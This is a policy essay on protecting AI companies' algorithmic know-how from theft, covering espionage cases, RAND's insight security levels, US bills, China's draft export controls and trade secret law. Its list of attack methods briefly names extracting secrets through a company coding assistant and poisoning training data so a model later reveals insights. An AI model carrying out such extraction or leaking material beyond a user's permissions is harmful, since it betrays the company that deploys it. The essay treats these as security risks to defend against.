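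In the most recent case, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Tucker (2026) reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device in company conference room* that the recorder was in a USB port behind a television, concealed in toilet paper. OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no sign that he had taken weights, source code or customer data. The charge is for attempting to intercept conversations, so it does not establish that OpenAI lost any know-how.

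These six cases are a biased sample. We know about them because a prosecutor, litigant, journalist or hacker disclosed them, whereas an employee who describes a training method to a friend leaves nothing for an investigator to find. Thefts of know-how are probably much more common than the record suggests, though nobody can say by how much.

### Aschenbrenner's case for secrets

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, sent the company's board a memo after the 2023 intrusion. He warned that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. He said it was for leaking other information and called the dismissal politically motivated. The company denied that his security concerns had led to it.

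Aschenbrenner then made his argument publicly in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series mostly about the race to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do anything the human brain can. He argued that AI companies had to protect both weights and algorithmic secrets, and that the secrets needed strong protection years before the weights did. He thought stealing GPT-4's weights without the recipe would do little for China. But the companies were already inventing the methods behind much more powerful future models, and a thief could already steal them.

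He also estimated their value. He thought better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, every year. American companies that kept their secrets could be years ahead, which he valued at 10 to 100 times as much computing power. At his yearly rate, an advantage of that size equals a lead of two to four years. By comparison, he thought American export controls on chips raised Chinese developers' computing costs about threefold.

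Aschenbrenner thought these secrets could be protected. Thousands of people had access to the most important ones, but he guessed that only dozens at each company needed the details of any one breakthrough. He pointed to trading firms, which keep their secrets even though their employees could give away the firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation.

The estimate of 10 to 100 times depends on American companies being years ahead if nothing leaks. The New York Times reported that same summer that Chinese systems were nearly as powerful as the leading American ones. Aschenbrenner answered that American researchers had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier, and that the gap would grow now that the leading companies had stopped. He also predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. None of the six cases confirms this prediction, though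 a competent intelligence service would try to keep any such case secret.

### What RAND counts as an insight

RAND's 2024 report on weights left the security of algorithms for later, and a second team published a report on it in July 2026. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed separately. The researchers also held eight interviews and searched the literature for past thefts and useful defences. Most participants were security specialists, and only two were listed in other key fields, one in AI research and one in AI safety. The findings are therefore more reliable on how spies work than on how much a security measure would slow research.

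The report defines algorithmic insights as "the novel techniques, methods, or design know-how that materially improve" an AI system's efficiency, performance or similar qualities. It divides them into three categories:

- Pretraining and training insights include model architectures, training algorithms and ways of cleaning or selecting data.
- Post-training insights include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.
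- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper to run or get better work out of it, for example through software that guides it through long tasks.

The definition excludes model weights, raw datasets and computing power. It also excludes public machine-learning knowledge, unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation.

If a licence used this wording, it would cover a data recipe, which most earlier texts did not, but only part of what Ding took. The software that coordinates Google's chips probably counts as an insight, but the chip designs probably do not, because the report treats computing as a separate input. A collection of reasoning examples generated by a company's own model is also hard to classify, because it is a dataset but hardly a raw one.

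Failed experiments are also hard to classify. Suppose Northgate, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, keeps a log of 200 training ideas that did not work. Nothing in the log "materially improves" a model, but it could save a rival months of effort. In RAND's notes for analysing the workshop, knowing what does not work counts as part of an insight. Elsewhere in the report, a wider test covers all know-how that "could meaningfully accelerate AI progress" if someone else obtained it. A drafter who wants to protect the log should use the wider test.

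Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what it would take to protect an insight from a given attacker, but they leave the company to choose which insights to keep secret. Some insights are dangerous, some would help medicine or science if shared, and the researchers regard the effect of spreading general improvements in AI as highly contested. A regulator who adopted their framework would have to choose which insights to protect or decide who chooses.

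### One recipe in three forms

The report lists four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect: its size and complexity, how many people need it, where it exists, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. Two more properties, how widely the insight applies and how long it stays useful, affect its value to a thief. The report found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. For example, the attention mechanism behind modern language models is one of the most valuable ideas in the field, yet it is simple enough for an engineer to explain in casual conversation.

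Suppose Northgate finds a better way to prepare web pages for pretraining. Northgate scores every page with a small model, discards the worst 60 percent and repeats the best tenth several times near the end of the training run. The recipe exists in three forms.

As code, it is 20,000 lines in a shared repository. A hundred engineers have access because they have to fix the code when it breaks, and many have copies on their laptops. A thief who takes the code gets a working version with every setting. Northgate can restrict access to the repository and watch for large downloads.

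As a document, it is an eight-page report with graphs showing how much each step helped. Northgate's research staff have read it, and its executives have seen the graphs on a slide. A thief with the report would have to write new code but would know which steps were worth implementing. Northgate can label the file, watermark it and ban printing, but none of these measures stops someone from photographing a screen.

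The recipe is short enough to remember as a single sentence, like the one describing it above, and a dozen researchers know it well enough to repeat it over dinner or at their next job. A listener would learn less than the code contains and would have to find the right settings by experiment. Northgate cannot erase what people remember, so it can only limit how many of them learn the whole recipe, train them to be careful, and remind them of their obligations when they leave.

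Protecting one form does not protect the other two, so the RAND team did not match particular defences to particular kinds of insight.

Weights are much easier to keep on a few servers, as RAND argued in 2024. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote both RAND reports, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most work at an AI company does not require direct access to the frontier weights, so even the strictest isolation would affect only small groups. According to the 2026 report, the strictest protection of insights would restrict daily work much more widely, because researchers have to read and discuss an insight to use it.

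### Forty-four ways to steal an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 methods of attack, 38 of which come from the earlier list for weights. They sort the methods into nine categories:

1. running unauthorised code
2. misusing real passwords and keys
3. breaking the access control system
4. getting around that system, for example through a badly configured server
5. attacks specific to AI, such as extracting information from a coding assistant
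6. human intelligence, including bribery, seduction and planted job candidates
7. access to data or networks, including eavesdropping
8. physical access to buildings and devices
9. attacks through suppliers

The six new methods exist because people can see, hear and repeat an insight. An attacker can draw an employee out in conversation, learn from former employees, look over someone's shoulder, watch or listen from outside a building, do the same from inside it, or poison training data so that a model later reveals insights. The alleged recorder at OpenAI would be an example of surveillance from inside a building. Only data poisoning takes much knowledge of AI.

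The experts judged which methods were feasible for each class of attacker. They thought even the weakest class, an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, could exploit exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, former employees and corrupted software packages. These methods work mostly because defenders are careless. The experts worried most about people, particularly well-meaning employees who reveal too much at a conference or social event, which software cannot prevent.

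A company's own AI tools add another risk. An assistant that can search the whole code base may answer an engineer's question using files the engineer has no permission to see. If Northgate separated its research teams but gave them all the same assistant, it could undo much of that separation.

### Five levels of protection

The report's five insight security levels (ISLs) are meant to stop the same five classes of attacker as the 2024 levels for weights, from amateurs to the most capable states. Each ISL includes everything in the ones below it.

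| Level | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private AI systems for internal testing, software that detects intrusions |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, encrypted disks, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Formal sensitivity labels, named compartments, no personal devices for research, monitoring for unusual staff behaviour |
| ISL4 | Isolated networks, two people to open the most sensitive material, remote work only from approved places, reporting of personal relationships |
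| ISL5 | Staff with security clearances, no remote work, living quarters on site, separate suppliers for different compartments |

A company must also meet a suitable weight security level, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. The two levels can differ; in the report's example, a company protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. A licence could therefore set a separate level for each.

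Compartments are the main defence. Northgate might put its data recipe in one and its model architecture in another, so that a spy on the data team could steal only the recipe. At ISL2, staff informally share secrets only with those who need to know. At ISL3, the company lists each compartment's members and enforces the boundaries with software. ISL4 adds encryption between compartments, and at ISL5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

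Separating teams in this way can hinder research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas. The best data recipe may depend on the architecture, and a data team that cannot see the architecture might never discover that. RAND acknowledges the problem, especially at ISL5, and advises companies to organise work so that fewer people need to cross the boundaries. That is harder to do for research, where nobody yet knows which ideas will be useful together, than for a finished product.

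The experts agreed on the first two levels and on the importance of compartments and staff security. They disagreed about physical measures such as soundproof rooms and shielding against electromagnetic leaks. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential against hostile states. The measures that would most hurt productivity were also highly controversial. The experts disagreed about whether the protection justified the burden, though hardly any disputed the burden itself or the threat.

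Aschenbrenner answers that a security measure that slows a company by 10 percent may be bad for the company but good for the country, provided all its American competitors accept the same delay. This is a reasonable argument for requiring such measures by law rather than leaving them voluntary. It is weaker for the highest security levels, where the delay could be far more than 10 percent.

A private company might also be unable to impose the highest levels alone. Vetting at ISL5 could need government help, and the secure buildings could take years. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China, and many of them might not pass a government background check. The Star notes that federal and California law bar OpenAI from refusing to employ people because of their nationality. No developer could lawfully and quickly meet a licence condition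 that required ISL5 immediately.

### What a stolen insight is worth

The RAND report cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. Someone whose methods are *t* months ahead therefore needs less computing by a factor of:

2^(t ÷ 8)

For a one-year lead, the factor is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Earlier sections put the price of 10^26 operations at $139 million. A developer with methods a year better could get the same result for about $49 million.

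According to the report, the computing used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Better methods multiply that by three, so effective computing grows about fifteenfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for about two-fifths of this growth and larger training runs for the rest, which supports Aschenbrenner's view that the two are similarly important.

But a thief rarely steals a year's progress at once. The trend combines hundreds of improvements, many of which researchers published at the time. Suppose an intruder takes one technique from Northgate that cuts training costs by 20 percent. That is worth about 2.6 months of average progress and saves $28 million on a $139 million run. The secret is valuable, but it gives far less than the tenfold or hundredfold advantage that Aschenbrenner had in mind. To gain that much, a thief would have to steal a large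 share of everything a leading company knows.

Some gains also depend on scale. For example, mathematics data added late in training helped Meta's small Llama 3 model but not its largest. A thief who tested the idea on a small model would have overestimated its benefit to a large one. Other gains, such as an improvement to a model's architecture, can save little compute in small runs but a lot in large ones. A thief without a large cluster could neither discover such a gain nor use it. An average over 11 years and many models is a poor guide to what one stolen technique will do in one run.

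Unlike stolen weights, an insight can improve every model that a thief trains later, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. The report gives the example of RLHF, which could have made every later model a rival trained much more useful if the rival had obtained it before publication.

The number of chips a thief needs depends on the kind of insight stolen. A pretraining recipe helps only organisations that can afford a pretraining run. Post-training and inference methods are much cheaper to apply, and the RAND researchers warn that small teams or even individuals could use them to strengthen open-weight models. DeepSeek spent $294,000 on turning V3 into R1, a sum a criminal group could raise. This weakens the argument behind the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule that know-how is of little use without thousands of advanced chips. If Northgate finds a cheap way to make open-weight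 models much better at hacking, the written method could be more dangerous if stolen than Northgate's pretraining recipe, even if the method has no commercial value.

DeepSeek also illustrates how a finished recipe can save money. Its figure of $5.6 million for V3's final training run excluded earlier research and experiments. The RAND report cites analysts who estimated DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Much of that hardware served other purposes, so the difference doesn't measure what the recipe cost to develop. But a thief who stole the final settings could avoid whatever DeepSeek spent on finding them.

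These savings are limited because an insight loses its value once something better replaces it or others find it independently. According to the report, this can take anything from weeks to years. Suppose the rival that stole Northgate's 20 percent saving trains two $139 million models a year. If other companies need two years to find the same technique, the theft saves the rival about $111 million. If they find it within a month, the theft may save the rival nothing, because it may not have started a run by then.

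The RAND report names reasoning models as a concept that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek also distilled o1, so R1 is not clean evidence of independent discovery. Either way, DeepSeek did not need to break into OpenAI to learn that the approach worked. Security rules could not have kept the idea secret after o1 launched, but they could still have protected the details of OpenAI's training method.

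This means the duty to keep an insight secret can end once another company publishes the technique, because guarding the idea then achieves very little. A company's own code may still deserve protection, and so may the knowledge of which published techniques it uses, since rivals waste a lot of computing on published ideas that don't help.

### Grading assets instead of listing them

A fixed list of protected assets would go out of date quickly, because an insight worth $100 million can become worthless within months. The alternative is to grade each asset by sensitivity and set security measures for each grade. RAND's framework already depends on such grading from ISL3 upwards, where companies must formally classify their material.

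The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project to write a technical standard for the highest grade of protection, meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. The project is based at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, and involves about 50 people from AI companies, chip suppliers, data centres and government. They want American developers to be able to switch to that level within three to six months of deciding to. The project has working groups on machines, networks, software, suppliers and staff security. The last of these matters for algorithmic insights because so many of them leak through people. A licence that adopted such a standard would still have to specify which assets need the highest grade of protection.

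For Northgate, one possible set of grades looks like this:

| Asset | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record of how it trained its best model | High | A well-equipped rival could build similar models, and few employees need all of it |
| Cheap method for making open-weight models better at hacking | High | Almost anyone could use it |
| Code for cleaning web pages | Medium | It is valuable, but a hundred engineers work in it every day |
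| Log of failed experiments | Medium | It saves a rival time but does not contain a working method |
| Technique that a competitor has just published | Low | Only Northgate's own version is still secret |

The first two rows show why a regulator could not simply adopt a company's existing grades. A company that graded its assets only by commercial value would put the training record at the top and the hacking method, which it may never sell, near the bottom.

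Northgate also has an incentive to choose low grades, since high ones slow its engineers down. A regulator could set the criteria, have an auditor check a sample of the grades and require Northgate to record why it lowered any of them. But the auditor would then need access to some of the company's most valuable secrets, which would add one more person who could leak them.

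## Laws that name code, data and know-how, and the case against them, 2025 to 2026

RAND's framework for algorithmic insights is voluntary. Since 2025, a few official texts have named code, data or know-how as well as weights. The main U.S. text to become law applies only to companies that work for the Pentagon.

### Section 1513 of the defence act

The US defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. Section 1513, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), orders the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the AI systems that the department acquires. The framework has to cover each system and "all associated components" of its development and deployment, including:

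- source code
- numerical parameters, including model weights
- "details of any methods and algorithms used to develop such system"
- data used to develop the system
- software for evaluating whether the system is trustworthy

None of the American security rules described so far lists as much. The item on methods would cover a data recipe even if it had little value.

The list depends, however, on what the Pentagon has acquired. If the hypothetical developer Northgate sells its large model to the Pentagon, the section covers the recipe behind that model. It does not cover Northgate's better recipe for its next model or its log of failed ideas, because Northgate used neither to build the system it sold. Yet Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for guarding secrets was mostly about methods for future models. It is also unclear whether the Pentagon "acquires" a system when it only buys access through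 an API.

Section 1513 binds the Secretary directly. Contractors that develop, deploy, store or host the systems have a duty only once the Secretary amends the defence procurement rules or takes similar action. Congress required a progress report within 180 days but set no deadline for the amendment. A company that turns down Pentagon work has no duty under the section.

Because "data used" includes public web pages, a list this long could easily have led to a rule nobody could follow, so Congress made the measures flexible. Security has to be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would cause, which means a public web page can be on the list and need no protection. The strictest requirements, for the systems that capable attackers want most, should give protection similar to what the government's own national security systems have. The Secretary must also take into account the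 harm from slowing AI development.

The advocacy group ARI argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that the section closes "a dangerous gap" in how the military protects its AI. That seems right for the AI that the military buys.

### The NSA playbook bills

The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, which four members of the U.S. House introduced in June 2025, gives know-how a more prominent place. The bill would have the National Security Agency (NSA) write an "AI Security Playbook" on defending advanced AI from theft. The NSA would have to identify information that would "meaningfully contribute" to a thief's progress in developing such AI, such as "core insights" about training, inference and engineering.

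This test depends on what a stolen item would do for the thief, so it can cover a file, a diagram or something an employee remembers. It applies only to theft by states and "other highly resourced actors", which leaves out a small criminal group with a cheap and dangerous method. The bill doesn't define "core insights". It covers AI with capabilities that the NSA's director decides would gravely threaten national security if stolen, so the director would choose the systems and the test would determine what to protect in them.

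In November, Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced their own version, the U.S. Congress' *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025). Young said in a press release quoted by FedScoop that it would give the NSA the tools "to safeguard U.S. innovation". The senators dropped "core insights" from the guidance. They asked the NSA to identify important elements of the "artificial intelligence supply chain", which includes models, computing environments, training data and other components needed to train or maintain a system. That description fits training code well, but it is hard to apply to ideas that people remember.

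"Core algorithmic insights" remain in the Senate bill's definition of technology theft. The bill uses the term "technology theft" in its definition of an attacker and in a catch-all item for other measures against theft. An NSA official could read the bill as covering algorithmic insights or as leaving them out. Both versions include theft through "exploitation of public interfaces", so they appear to cover the distillation that H.R. 8283 would punish separately.

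Both bills would require the NSA to write the guidance, but developers would not have to follow it. The House version also specifies that its request for the NSA to study government involvement in security does not authorise any regulation. AGORA's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) still listed that version as a proposal in January 2026. The bills that would directly regulate frontier developers offer less wording to copy. For example, the theft provision in the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act names only weights.

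### China's draft export list

China's government went into much more technical detail. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them concerning AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The text, published in *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026) by the state news agency Xinhua (新华网), sorts the AI technologies into large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

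China would bar companies from exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, or of agents built for defence and critical infrastructure, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026). The ban also covers technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), Xinhua's account of the commerce ministry's explanation. AI-assisted methods of finding software flaws would need a licence. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) mentions designs for AI chips built in layers.

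For large models, the numbers come from 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine South Wind Window. Exporting a model's core technology would need a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its capabilities rank in the world's top ten

Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. A ranking is an awkward legal test because an unchanged model can drop off the list when foreign competitors improve.

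The ministries exempted technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. 荣 concludes that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would face no real restriction, but that ERNIE 5.0, which is closed, would be restricted. A company that wants to release a restricted model openly would get an automatic licence, according to *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) from the Chinese business news outlet Caixin (财新网). The government would learn of the release and normally allow it.

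The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves out of China. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad counts, but providing access through an API, a website, an app or subscription software does not. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that this could let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad. It also reports that in July officials had discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

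The ministry also excludes "lightweight" deployment on users' own devices. This is a larger security gap, because a small version of a restricted model, including its weights, could be stored on a foreign phone. It is another case of a definition written for large models that omits the smaller models distilled from them.

Part of this is already in force. Since October 16, exporters have had to register before they sell or license a listed technology abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of it. That duty lasts until the final list takes effect. The public comment period ended on November 15. However, the rules don't cover how companies store anything, and an engineer who leaves with a recipe will not register first.

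### What trade secret law protects

American law already defines valuable know-how broadly, under the term "trade secret". New York's legislature put a version of the definition in the original RAISE Act, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). A trade secret can be nearly any business or technical information, including a method, a formula or code. The information must have "independent economic value, actual or potential", because competitors do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means, and its owner must have made "efforts that are reasonable under the circumstances to maintain its secrecy". Federal law uses almost the same wording.

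Courts have applied the definition for decades. It can cover failed experiments, because knowing that an expensive idea does not work can be worth money to a competitor. RAND's definition of an insight handles failed experiments badly.

But trade secret law lets owners decide what to do with their secrets. Northgate may keep its data recipe secret, sell it or post it online. If it leaves the recipe on an open server, it may lose the right to sue people who use it, but it has not broken trade secret law.

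If a security licence copied the condition about reasonable efforts, a company with worse security would have less to protect. Suppose the licence ordered Northgate to protect "all trade secrets used in training", and Northgate made no effort to keep its recipe secret. The recipe would then not be a trade secret, so Northgate would have no duty to protect it. A drafter would have to keep the condition about value and delete the one about effort.

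Economic value is also an imperfect measure of danger. Northgate may never sell its cheap method for making open-weight models better at hacking. A court might still find that the method has potential economic value, because a ransomware gang could profit from it, but a regulator worried about terrorists would do better to mention harm directly.

The original RAISE Act did none of this. It used the term "trade secrets" only to let developers redact parts of the safety protocol they had to publish. The attorney general could request a nearly unredacted copy. The act required developers to report a theft only when someone took model weights. Northgate could therefore redact its recipe as a trade secret and would not have to report its theft.

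### Vagueness and audits

Critics of a wider duty can fairly object that a phrase like "core insights" is too vague for a company to apply. An engineer cannot tell whether a small change to the learning rate counts as one. Nobody can count the copies of an idea either, whereas an auditor can compare a register of weights with the machines that hold them.

Courts decide disputes about vague trade secrets, and in California an owner has to describe the secret with reasonable particularity before it can demand evidence from the other side. But that happens after somebody has allegedly taken something, and a licence holder needs to know its duties beforehand.

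The better reply is that a regulator can audit conduct by checking who has permission to open a repository, whether sensitive documents are labeled and whether departing staff went through exit procedures. These checks would have been relevant in Linwei Ding's case at Google. But someone must still decide which ideas to protect this way.

### Publication

A duty to guard know-how can turn into a ban on publishing it. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it, and the US government told him he needed an arms export licence. A Ninth Circuit appeals panel ruled for him, two to one, in *Bernstein v. United States* in 1999. The majority treated the source code as speech and found the licensing rules an unconstitutional prior restraint (a restriction imposed before publication), because officials had too much discretion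 and applicants had no assurance of a quick decision or proper review by a judge.

The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. But another appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that year that the First Amendment protects source code. A regulator with unlimited power to veto AI papers would probably lose in court.

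The government has one much stronger secrecy law, the Atomic Energy Act. Its category of "Restricted Data" includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless officials have declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a classified document.

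In 1979 the government used this law against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication that March. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter with similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine ran its article. No higher court ruled on whether this use of the law was constitutional.

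A born-secret rule for AI would be far worse than the one for nuclear weapons, because a better training method helps anyone who trains a model, while few people have a lawful private use for a weapon design. Under an AI rule, a student who independently discovered Northgate's training method would break the law by explaining it to a friend.

A licence can avoid most of this by binding only the licence holder and guarding against theft, without restricting deliberate publication. However, Northgate could then publish its hacking method. If lawmakers want to stop that, they should write a separate, narrow rule for methods that give direct help with mass harm, with a short deadline for the decision and an appeal to a court. The defence act has less of a problem because its duties come with a contract the company chose to sign.

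### Safety research and whistleblowers

Exempting safety research would be complicated, because the same technique often makes a model both safer and more useful. RAND's example of an insight that could have helped a rival is RLHF (training on people's judgements), and safety researchers did much of the early work on it. If a security law had kept RLHF inside one company, outside researchers would have had a harder time finding its faults, such as the tendency to reward answers that flatter the user.

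Sharing under an agreement harms security less than publication does, and it still lets outsiders check a company's work. A licence could expressly permit this if the recipient protects the material to a suitable standard. University groups would struggle to meet a high standard, and I expect companies would refuse most of them if the licence were at risk.

Employees who report danger need a clearer guarantee. Federal trade secret law gives immunity to someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity doesn't cover an employee who reports a lawful project because they think it is dangerous. California's SB 53 protects some of these employees, those who work on the most serious risks, when they report a substantial danger to the public.

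A company could still use a new secrecy duty to frighten people out of reporting misconduct. Northgate might put its highest label on a memo showing that it had ignored a failed safety test, then accuse whoever reported it of endangering its licence. The licence should therefore state that a protected report never counts as a security breach, and that a company may not label information to hide misconduct.

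### Job changes and competition

California, where several of the leading developers are based, does not enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. Federal trade secret law also bars judges from stopping someone from taking a job merely because of what that person knows. A licence condition that made Northgate responsible for everything its former staff remembered would push it to sue them or look for ways around these rules.

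The condition could instead apply to what Northgate does while people work there: how many of them learn the whole recipe, whether they can copy it to a private account, and what the company tells them when they leave. This would not prevent every leak, because a researcher who remembers one good idea will probably use it at the next job. But the judge who dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI was right to worry about making ordinary interview questions risky.

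The effect on competition is a harder problem. The leading companies would already like to keep their methods from rivals, and a legal duty would give them a respectable reason to do so. The duty would also burden them less than smaller companies. Northgate can divide 2,000 researchers into compartments, but a start-up with 40 may have five people who each need to know everything. A compute threshold exempts the start-up only until its first very large training run, when it is beginning to compete with Northgate and a delay would do the most harm.

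Proportional measures, like those in section 1513, would help with the cost but would not help academics and small companies that rely on published methods. The large developers had stopped publishing most of their important work before any of these laws existed, so a security duty might change less than critics fear. The duty could still make that secrecy harder to reverse, which is another reason to leave companies free to publish.

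### One technique under three drafting methods

Suppose Northgate finds a new way to grade an agent's intermediate steps during reinforcement learning. It looks promising in a small trial, and in a full-sized run it cuts the computing needed by 30 percent. The technique consists of 300 lines of code and a six-page memo, and nine researchers could explain it from memory. Eight months later, a university group publishes the main idea without Northgate's settings.

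A fixed list is the simplest method. Suppose a licence applied the items in section 1513 to all Northgate's frontier models. The list would not cover the technique during the small trial, because Northgate had not yet used the technique to develop any of those models. Once Northgate used it in a full-sized run, "source code" would cover the 300 lines and "methods" would cover the memo. Northgate would know this without hiring an expert. But the list would not distinguish the technique from thousands of trivial ones, and it would still cover the technique after the university group had published it.

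Adding numbers makes a list narrower. One restricted item in China's draft, as 荣 describes it, covers planning technology for agents that can:

- break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps
- divide the task correctly at least 80 percent of the time
- succeed at 90 percent or more of the steps

If Northgate's technique raised the success rate from 88 to 92 percent, it would qualify. One that raised it from 60 to 89 percent would not, though it would be the greater advance. The threshold also means less than it appears to. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of finishing all 20 is:

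0.9^20 = 0.12

An agent that fails seven-eighths of its long tasks could meet the test. China's commerce ministry defends its approach by noting that most items have specific technical indicators, so companies can tell whether the controls apply to them. It also promises to remove outdated technology from the catalogue (华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reprints its answers). Officials would have to revise the list very often to keep it current.

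An effect test, like the one in the House playbook bill, follows the value more closely. If a foreign state planned a reinforcement learning run costing $60 million and lasting 90 days, Northgate's technique would save it $18 million, or 27 days on the same chips. The money is trivial to a state, but the time might not be. Northgate and the regulator could each find an honest expert to support their view of whether that saving "meaningfully" contributes. Nobody could make the estimate during the small trial, because results from small runs often fail to carry over to large ones. After the university's paper, the thief would gain only Northgate's settings, and the duty would probably end.

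Under the remaining method, Northgate would designate its own sensitive techniques and someone else would review its choices. When Northgate decided to use the technique in a frontier run, it would record the technique, grade it and tell the nine researchers. They would then know exactly what they had to protect, which neither of the other methods guarantees.

| Stage | Fixed list from section 1513 | Effect test | Designation with review |
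|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial | Not covered | Unclear | Covered only if Northgate acts early |
| Full-sized run | Covered | Probably covered | Covered if Northgate grades it honestly |
| After the university's paper | Still covered | Settings at most | Northgate can lower the grade |

Random audits would make it riskier for Northgate to designate too little. Say Northgate made 200 significant changes to its training methods in a year without designating them, and 10 of these should have been on the register. An auditor who picks 20 of the 200 at random has about a 66 percent chance of finding at least one of the 10. Picking 40 raises the chance to about 90 percent. These figures assume the auditor can recognise an important technique and Northgate's records include every change.

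Designation with review suits this technique best, but the reviewer needs a standard, which the effect test can supply. For example, "saves at least a tenth of the computing in a frontier run" would be easier to argue about than "core insight". Methods that are dangerous without being efficient would need a separate standard. A short fixed list would still be useful for things whose status rarely changes, such as the main training code.

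The register would itself be worth stealing, because a spy could use it to learn which of Northgate's thousands of files to look for. Northgate could list techniques under code names and keep the descriptions in the same compartments as the techniques.
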